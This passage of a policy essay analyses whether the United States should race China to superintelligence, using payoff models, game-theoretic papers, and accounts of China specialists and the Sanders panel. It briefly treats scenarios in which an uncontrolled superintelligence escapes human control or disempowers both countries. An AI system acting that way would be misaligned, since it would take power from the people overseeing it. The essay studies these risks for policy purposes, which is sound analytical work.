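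Knowing more about China can settle whether a plan mentions AGI or how many chips a company has, but not how much risk the United States should accept. A person could agree with Sheehan about every Chinese document and still want chip controls out of concern about the Chinese military or the police in Xinjiang.

The specialists' influence also depends on who holds office. In January 2026 the Trump administration formally allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, loosening a policy that former CSET staff had helped build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the government still hasn't decided what the controls should achieve or how to measure their success.

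### One main funder and a short list of authors

Besides CSET, Coefficient Giving has funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. It also funds Transformer, so it has supported both sides of the argument about a race, and nobody could fairly accuse it of buying a single conclusion. A funder can still influence which questions people study. Researchers who depend on a donor concerned with catastrophe have more reason to ask what Chinese scientists think about loss of control than how a county government buys software, although the second question might reveal more about Chinese AI policy.

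The alternatives to relying on one large foundation also have drawbacks. According to Schneider and Prasad, companies and foreign governments, including Japan's and Taiwan's, usually fund think tank research one year at a time, in grants of under $250,000. Defence contractors give more, but they may profit from alarming findings. Universities should be the natural place for independent work on China, but academics earn tenure through peer-reviewed research and have to fit policy work into nights and weekends. Many American academics also grew reluctant to work with policymakers after the Vietnam War. Depending on one foundation is a weakness, but the field would probably be much smaller without its money.

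The small number of authors may be a bigger problem. In the reading list's section on policy inside China, Wagner and colleagues direct readers to Concordia at least eight times and to Ding's articles, interviews or newsletter at least six times. One of the compilers is also a cited author, and so are all three people they thank for comments, including Ding. The repetition is understandable, because the compilers had trouble finding good material on many subjects. But if Concordia misreads a Chinese standard, several later papers could repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it independently.

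The little recent evidence on jobs is not very encouraging. 80,000 Hours is unsure how many full-time China researchers groups such as GovAI can employ, and suggests that people who can't get a post might volunteer or work on contract. It says full-time translation jobs in AI safety are hard to find. It thinks leading American and British AI companies rarely advertise policy jobs focused on China, although their executives now make claims about China that affect national policy.

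CSET still has an audience at the US-China Commission, which had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Andrew Lohn, a CSET researcher, testified there on 30 April 2026. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) describes his team as a small one that studies AI and cybersecurity and what it takes to build advanced AI. That knowledge is useful for a hearing on how China acquires the technology, but a CSET witness is not necessarily a specialist in Chinese politics.

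### Suspicion in both countries

Experience in China can improve someone's analysis but make it harder for them to find work. Toner has said that spending a long time in China, or staying in close touch with Chinese citizens, could make it harder to get an American security clearance. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit might rule a person out of some Western government jobs. It also warns that working at Zhipu or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which both face American trade restrictions, could limit later work with American partners. Chinese students face closer background checks in the United States, and since 2020 they have needed security vetting to take postgraduate AI courses in Britain.

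Beijing also applies pressure. In March 2021 it sanctioned MERICS, Europe's leading think tank on China, in retaliation for European sanctions on Chinese officials. The sanctions barred those named from travelling to China or doing business there. Some Chinese public jobs, such as police posts, may also exclude applicants who have studied abroad for more than six months.

These rules give specialists reasons to censor themselves, though it is hard to show how many do, because readers don't see what was left out. A foreign researcher who needs another visa may leave Xinjiang out of an article about AI. Concordia works from Beijing and presumably has to consider what the authorities will tolerate. An American hoping for a security clearance may decline an invitation to a conference in Shanghai and so write with less knowledge.

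Geoffrey Miller found that people at the Chinese university where he taught felt freer to speak than Westerners assume, apart from a short list of forbidden subjects that includes criticism of Xi and the Party. He would bet that they can discuss extinction from AI, and Zeng Yi's interview with the *People's Daily* supports this. Chinese experts can therefore say in public that AI might escape human control, but they could hardly say that Xi would misuse AI that stayed under control. Fear that he would is one of the main reasons Americans want to stay ahead.

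### The Sanders panel

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of AI's dangers at the Capitol. Zeng joined online, as did Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor and State Council adviser. Critics attacked the invitation before either had spoken. In Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026), Representative Pat Harrigan objected to giving China "a seat at the table" and pointed to Tsinghua's ties to the Party. Michael Sobolik, a China policy expert at the Hudson Institute, said he respected Sanders's concerns but would not discuss them in partnership with a foreign adversary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen also criticised the invitation, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

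The critics were right that both men have official connections. Xue chairs a national committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up, and Zeng has ties to the same committee. But people without those connections would know much less about what Chinese officials are considering. The discussion was also livestreamed, so anyone could judge what they said. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists could talk to each other. Within about a week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

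A senator can ignore this kind of criticism more easily than a junior analyst who still has to apply for a security clearance. If such attacks become routine, some Americans will stop inviting Chinese experts and rely on other Americans to tell them what those experts think.

Zeng and Xue both spoke at the panel, which Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) calls a rare cross-border discussion. Max Tegmark of MIT talked about companies trying to build superintelligence they don't know how to control. Zeng said that present systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate how much the systems understand. Xue blamed the weakness of international rules on uncertainty about the risks and on tension between China and the United States. Both agreed with the other panellists that a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction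 from AI was not an exaggeration.

English-speaking readers seldom get Chinese views so directly. Transformer quotes five specialists on China's approach to AI, and only Ng works for an organisation based in China. The reading list's compilers describe themselves as non-Chinese, and chose many English sources because they expected few readers to know Chinese well.

Many of the Chinese researchers who are closest to policy have jobs in think tanks and university departments with government ties. 80,000 Hours thinks that Chinese citizenship matters most for these jobs, and that graduates of the top Chinese universities are most likely to get the most influential ones. Much of what these researchers write is advice to their own government, in Chinese. CSET and Ding have translated some Chinese experts' writing into English, but the translators decide which experts foreigners can read.

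## Whether the case for racing depends on what China intends

Specialists can correct a claim about China without changing anyone's mind about what the United States should do. Some people who want the United States to race to superintelligence think China's present intentions are irrelevant, and so do some who think a race would be a disaster. If either group is right, the disputes over Chinese plans, companies and speeches matter much less than they seem to.

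### Two reasons to ignore intentions

The argument for racing is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. A government that wants AI in its factories this year may want AGI next year, and foreigners can't be sure what its leaders intend. Building up chips, power stations and trained engineers takes years. A cautious planner therefore prepares for what China could do, whatever it now says or wants. Michael Kuiken defended the US-China Commission's Manhattan Project proposal in roughly this way. Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Feldman write in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even a China with no interest in frontier AI would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence.

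The argument against racing hardly depends on the builder's motives. It holds that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so one would harm everyone no matter who built it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if the United States lost control of its system, the system might disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American domination. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that a Chinese superintelligence would threaten America whether or not Beijing could control it.

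Both arguments are partly right, but each depends on unstated judgements about how bad the outcomes would be. A small model makes those judgements explicit.

### A model of the choice

This model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. They measure how good each outcome would be for America, with loss of control set at 0. America either races to superintelligence or holds, meaning it stops trying to get there. With probability p, China races whatever America does. Otherwise, China copies America's choice.

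| | China races regardless (probability p) | China follows America (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| America holds | L = 20 | H = 80 |
| America races | R = 50 | R = 50 |

America gets R if it races, whichever kind of China it faces, and can expect (1 − p)H + pL if it holds. Holding is therefore better when p is below (H − R)/(H − L), which is 0.5 with these numbers. Racing is worth 50, while holding is worth 62 at p = 0.3 and 38 at p = 0.7. Two people who disagree only about China could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to race.

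Their disagreement about China matters only because L is below R and R is below H. Someone who puts R above H will want to race even if China is certain to hold, because they think a race would be better for America than mutual restraint. They might think the danger is small and the benefits of early superintelligence are huge. Someone who puts R below L will want to hold even if China is certain to race, because they think a two-sided race would be worse for America than a Chinese project running alone. For example, a race might make war or loss of control much more likely, or China might make slow progress without an American project to follow.

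The danger of uncontrollable AI lowers both R and L, because a Chinese project running alone could also end in loss of control, so it doesn't necessarily put R below L. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 62.5 to America after a race and 25 if only China raced, and the chance of losing control is the same in both cases. A 20% chance gives the original numbers.

| Chance of losing control | R | L | America should hold if p is below |
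|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5 | 25 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 50 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 31.3 | 12.5 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.95 |

So what China will do still matters to Americans who fear losing control of AI, unless they think the loss is practically certain. But the more seriously they take the danger, the surer they should be that China will race regardless before they decide to race themselves. This makes the four-step argument that Thompson kept hearing harder to defend, because it starts by granting that the danger is serious and then relies on the claim that China won't slow down.

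Planning for the worst, as in the argument for racing, means setting p at 1. If the real figure is 0.3, this leaves America 12 points worse off. A planner who considers only the worst case also has no reason to prefer racing to holding, because both can end in the same worst outcome, loss of control.

A better point is that intentions can change, so p has to cover the whole time America would be holding, not just this year. If China had a 10% chance each year of deciding to race, the chance would reach 41% over five years and 52% over seven, so a short hold could make sense even if a long one didn't. But America might notice the change and start again. If it noticed early enough to raise L from 20 to 40, it could hold at any p below 0.75. People who distrust everything Beijing says should therefore care a great deal about whether outsiders could see a Chinese project starting.

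The model also gives a value for knowing whether China will follow. At p = 0.5, racing and holding are both worth 50. If America could find out before choosing, it would hold if China would follow and race if it wouldn't, for an average of 65. The knowledge is therefore worth 15 points at p = 0.5, more than at any other p, and 9 points at 0.3 or 0.7.

No real specialist can offer certainty. If a specialist identifies each kind of China correctly 80% of the time, the advice is worth 9 points at p = 0.5 but nothing at p = 0.1. At p = 0.1, even after the specialist warns that China will race, the chance that it will is only 31%, so America should still hold. Fallible expertise is useful mainly to people who are close to undecided, and many of those who argue most loudly about China have already made up their minds.

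### How racing can create a racing rival

In the model, p is a fixed fact about China, but it probably depends partly on what America does. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem in a 1978 article, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma". When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less secure and arm in turn, and all of them can end up worse off even if none wanted to attack. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for defence look the same as weapons for attack.

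AI may well have both features. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that analysts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers. The paper adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can each conclude from the same evidence that it is ahead, or that it is about to be overtaken.

If America races against a China that would have followed its lead, it gets an outcome worth 50 instead of 80. It would also have no way of discovering the mistake, because both kinds of China race once America does. Americans would see China racing and conclude that they had been right.

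The evidence available now has the same problem. Chinese companies have become more interested in AGI and self-improving AI while American companies have been racing towards both. This interest could mean that the Chinese companies are determined to build them, or only that they are copying the leaders, so it is poor evidence of what they would do if the leaders stopped.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they share Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 worry that talk of a race could help start one. The strength of this effect is uncertain. Beijing has its own reasons for wanting advanced AI, and American speeches may matter less to it than American chip controls.

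Chinese leaders face the same choice about America. If they value the outcomes as the model supposes America does, and think there is a 70% chance that America will race regardless, they should race too, even if they would much prefer that both countries held back. To an American analyst, they would then look as if they had always meant to race. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington hasn't consistently behaved like a racer either, since it has loosened its controls on chip sales. But a Chinese analyst who reads that America intends to dominate AI could reasonably put the chance of America racing at 70% or higher.

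### Whether both countries could hold

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the assumptions used to justify it. They grant that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, understand this and want above all to survive. If these assumptions are true, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons.

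- **War.** If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, America loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.
- **Loss of control.** A system could overpower every army and every rival AI only if its abilities improved very suddenly. That would leave little time to work out how to control it, and a race would leave even less.
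- **Tyranny.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. A race to protect democracy from China could end democracy in America.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, which Graylin calls a stag hunt, each country prefers to hold back if the other does.

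They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for each country if both hold and 1 for each if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds alone gets 0. (The printed table matches their description only if each cell lists the second country's payoff first.) With these numbers, a country should hold if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. They infer that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. But they made up the numbers, and the one in nine threshold depends on mutual restraint being ten times as good as a race.

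Another of their examples points the other way. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would build the system, but not if it lowered its estimate for China to 5%. An error of 15 percentage points about China would therefore determine whether it took a 10% risk with human survival.

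Their argument is weakest if China's leaders have not yet noticed what superintelligence could do. They say America would then have no reason to race, because nobody would be racing against it. Aschenbrenner would answer that this is the best time to get ahead. Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence would also have no reason to bomb data centres over it. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, accept that such complacency may reduce the danger of a preventive war, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. So if the specialists are right that Beijing isn't "AGI-pilled", the danger of preventive war, one of the main arguments against racing, is smaller for now.

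Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verification. According to research they cite, arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. They think superintelligence is a favourable case for verification because a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that look different from ordinary commercial ones. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power. The compute needed to match a given result has been falling fast, so this is a serious worry for any agreement meant to last more than a few years. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by contrast, considers ordinary arms control ill-suited to AGI and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate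 military from civilian uses.

Whether the countries are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, as later models make clear. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard who can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They vary the cost of a catastrophe, the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Four situations result:

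| Situation | What the two countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because catastrophe would cost far more than winning could gain |
| Preemption | Both race, even if they expect it to end badly |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

America needs to guess China's choice mainly in the Trust situation. But to know which situation it is in, it has to know how bad Chinese leaders think a catastrophe would be. The size of the gap between the two countries also matters, because preemption is most likely when they are nearly level.

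Roussel and colleagues released this paper before it had been peer reviewed, and they took the 15% from surveys that asked about somewhat different outcomes. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. Leonard Dung is an author of this paper, Rendall's paper and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), so the three are not three independent judgements. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, starts from the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which racing is hardest to avoid. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, concludes that adding catastrophic risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

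### What a lead would buy

The best published case for racing is probably still Aschenbrenner's, because it takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that the risks are greatest in a tight race, when nobody can stop for safety without risking falling behind. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", he writes. America could use part of its lead to do alignment research at the most dangerous moment, and it could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

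*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If AI development can't be paused, America can't use a lead to make anything safer, and winning the race only determines whose system escapes. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on America being able to stop later.

An older model gives him some support. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1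 minus its "enmity" if a rival succeeds, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then ask how careful the teams would be if each responded as well as it could to the others. They find that more enmity always makes a disaster more likely, and that more teams usually do. Their surprising result is about information. The danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

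| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters a lot, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Capability matters little, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

(In the first two rows capability varies from 0 to 2, so differences in skill can outweigh any saving on safety. In the last it varies from 0 to 0.5.)

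When both teams know both capabilities, the better team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. If it is 0.25 ahead and enmity is 1, it has to cut its safety level to 0.25 to stop the other team from overtaking it, which means a 75% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it can be completely safe. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether the race is close, so it has less reason to cut safety. The exception is in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little. There, it is safer for the teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

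The result is an average over large and small leads. The leader takes more care when it learns that its rival is far behind, and less when it learns that the rival is close. In this model, a false report that China had caught up would therefore do harm by leading America to drop precautions that its lead allowed.

The model is also very simple. The teams compete once and can't make agreements, and no team would prefer a disaster to another team's success. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that real researchers knew almost nothing, even about themselves, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. By 2026 anyone could test the leading Chinese AI models, so the two countries were much closer to knowing each other's capabilities, except for unreleased models.

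This is consistent with the earlier result that knowing China's intentions is worth up to 15 points, because there only America learns what China will choose, whereas in "Racing to the Precipice" every team learns what the others can do and adjusts. An accurate analysis of Chinese capability could help Washington make a better decision but still make the race more dangerous if both governments read it.

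Rendall and colleagues raise several objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. US leaders would have to want to use the lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without going to war. America would then have to frighten China into accepting its terms, or disarm it without unacceptable harm. The resulting monopoly could also give power to a dictator at home.

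Aschenbrenner's plan depends more than most on China's capabilities, though less on its intentions. Another difficulty is that racing may not lengthen the lead very much, since it also gives Chinese developers more to copy. America could still gain if it kept its best models secret, though it would then have to protect them from spies. And to stop in time, it would have to know how large its lead was. A government that believed it was a year ahead when it was only four months ahead might pause for too long and lose its lead.

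### What losing would cost

Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. The largest part of the dispute over L, the value to America of holding while China races, is about whether superintelligence would give a country such an advantage.

Thompson asked Matt Sheehan whether American companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with China. "The prisoner's dilemma dynamic is real," Sheehan replied, but he doubted that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has said that a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan, whose expertise is in Chinese AI policy rather than nuclear weapons, said that people who work on nuclear security have a very hard time accepting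 this.

The two halves of his answer are more consistent than they seem. In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, each country should race whatever the other intends, so no knowledge of China could change that choice. But if the countries expect to face the same choice again, a country that cheats now loses the other's cooperation later.

Suppose that a country that races while the other holds back gets 90 for one round, and that both race in every round after that. If mutual restraint is worth 80 a round and mutual racing is worth 50, holding back is better as long as the chance of another round is at least 25%. A decisive strategic advantage would end the game, because the loser could never retaliate. So if Sheehan is right to doubt such an advantage, the two countries could learn to manage the dilemma he accepts.

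Graylin treats the security side of the rivalry as a repeated prisoner's dilemma of this kind. He recommends tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. He calls this mathematically optimal, but no strategy does best against every opponent. Tit for tat also works only if each side can see what the other did, which is fairly easy with a chip ban and much harder with a secret training run.

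People who believe in a decisive advantage have two main replies. One is that a small lead could become a large one. IAPS argues that the first group to automate AI research could improve its systems fast enough to pull far ahead, then use them to interfere with its rivals' work and build economic, industrial and finally military superiority. The other is that superintelligence might invent a weapon nobody has thought of. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a "wonder weapon" that could get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems, and relays a comparison with the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

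For a nuclear power, the question is whether its weapons would survive. A superintelligence might find its submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile defence that stopped every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They are less sure that anyone can know, and compare people guessing what a superintelligence could do to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is fair, but it supports neither side, since it implies that Bessent can't predict what a superintelligence could do either.

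Only a small part of this depends on China. China has a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States, so a technology that could find and destroy missiles would threaten China sooner. If Chinese leaders came to share Bessent's view of superintelligence, they would have more reason than Americans to fear coming second. Rendall and colleagues add that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

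LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the race. It reasons that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, and if AGI breaks deterrence, the result will gravely endanger international security whoever wins. The first point is a good reason to raise L. The second is weaker than it seems, because an outcome can be dangerous whoever wins and still be much worse for the loser.

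Even without a decisive advantage, a China with better AI could break into American networks, improve its weapons and put pressure on America's allies. If these harms put L at 40 instead of 20, America should hold only when p is below 0.75. Sheehan's doubt about a decisive advantage therefore weakens the case for racing, but the choice still depends on what China would do.

America could also try to make losing less harmful. The *Time* article suggests threatening to sabotage Chinese data centres with cyberattacks if China came close to superintelligence first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America more resilient and better able to counter hostile AI, without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Both ideas would raise L if they worked. Sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent,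 but resilience would be useful almost whatever China intends.

### Which mistakes about China would change the answer

A mistake about China changes the decision only if it moves p or L past the point where racing and holding are equally good. The examples below use the model's original numbers unless the table gives others.

| Mistake | Effect | Does it change the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a few companies' ambitions as a government decision to race | p looks like 0.7 when it is 0.3 | Yes, America races when it should hold |
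| Treating the lack of a state AGI project as a promise to hold | p looks like 0.3 when it is 0.7 | Yes, America holds when it should race |
| Overlooking how far Chinese developers depend on American ones, at p = 0.7 | L looks like 20 when it is 40 | Yes, since holding is worth 52 and not 38 |
| Misjudging China's lag by a few months, at p = 0.3 | L looks like 20 when it is 15 | No, since holding is still worth 60.5 |
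| Mistranslating the Five-Year Plan's term for AGI | p looks like 0.35 when it is 0.25 | No, since holding is better at both |

The last two mistakes could matter to someone already close to undecided. A few months could also matter a great deal to a government following Aschenbrenner's plan, because the government has to know when to stop. But most arguments over a single document or test score are too small to change the decision by themselves.

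Sullivan and Feldman show which policies depend on whether China is racing. Their essay, which Kritik Bakış (2026) reprinted, sorts possible futures by whether superintelligence is possible, whether rivals can easily catch up, and whether China is racing. If superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing, they think Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project and would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them. If China is not racing, they see no need for such a project, and America could more comfortably slow down on its own to let safety keep up. They think America should protect its best models from theft in both cases, so misjudging China could lead to an unnecessary Manhattan Project but would not make that protection unnecessary.

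If catching up is easy, China's intentions make less difference to what America should do. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman would have America race defensively if China is racing. If China isn't racing, they find the case for holding back somewhat stronger, but still consider it risky because China could race in secret. If superintelligence isn't possible, they expect a long contest over innovation, with lower stakes and no need for emergency spending. Someone who is right about China could therefore still choose badly if they are wrong about the technology.

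"China is not racing" can also mean several things that support different policies, so an American who hears it from a specialist needs to ask which one is meant. It may mean that China would hold if America did, which is a reason to hold. It may mean that China would stay out even if America sprinted. America could then race alone, and if it valued that at 90, it would do better to race than to hold. Or it may mean that Chinese developers are content to follow for now but would keep going if America stopped. They would then count as racing whatever America did, although they look relaxed at present.

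Anyone who says America must race because of China should be willing to say what America ought to do if China were certain to hold back. If the answer is still to race, the argument doesn't depend on what China intends, and no China specialist could change it. People who want America to stop can ask themselves whether they would still want that if China were certain to continue. Some would, because they think any superintelligence would almost certainly escape control, or that China would make slow progress on its own.

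For everyone else, the important figure is the chance that China would continue if America stopped. The specialists' best evidence bears on that chance only indirectly, because it is about what Chinese leaders and companies are doing while America races. So far no American government has held back or seriously offered to, so Beijing hasn't had to respond.
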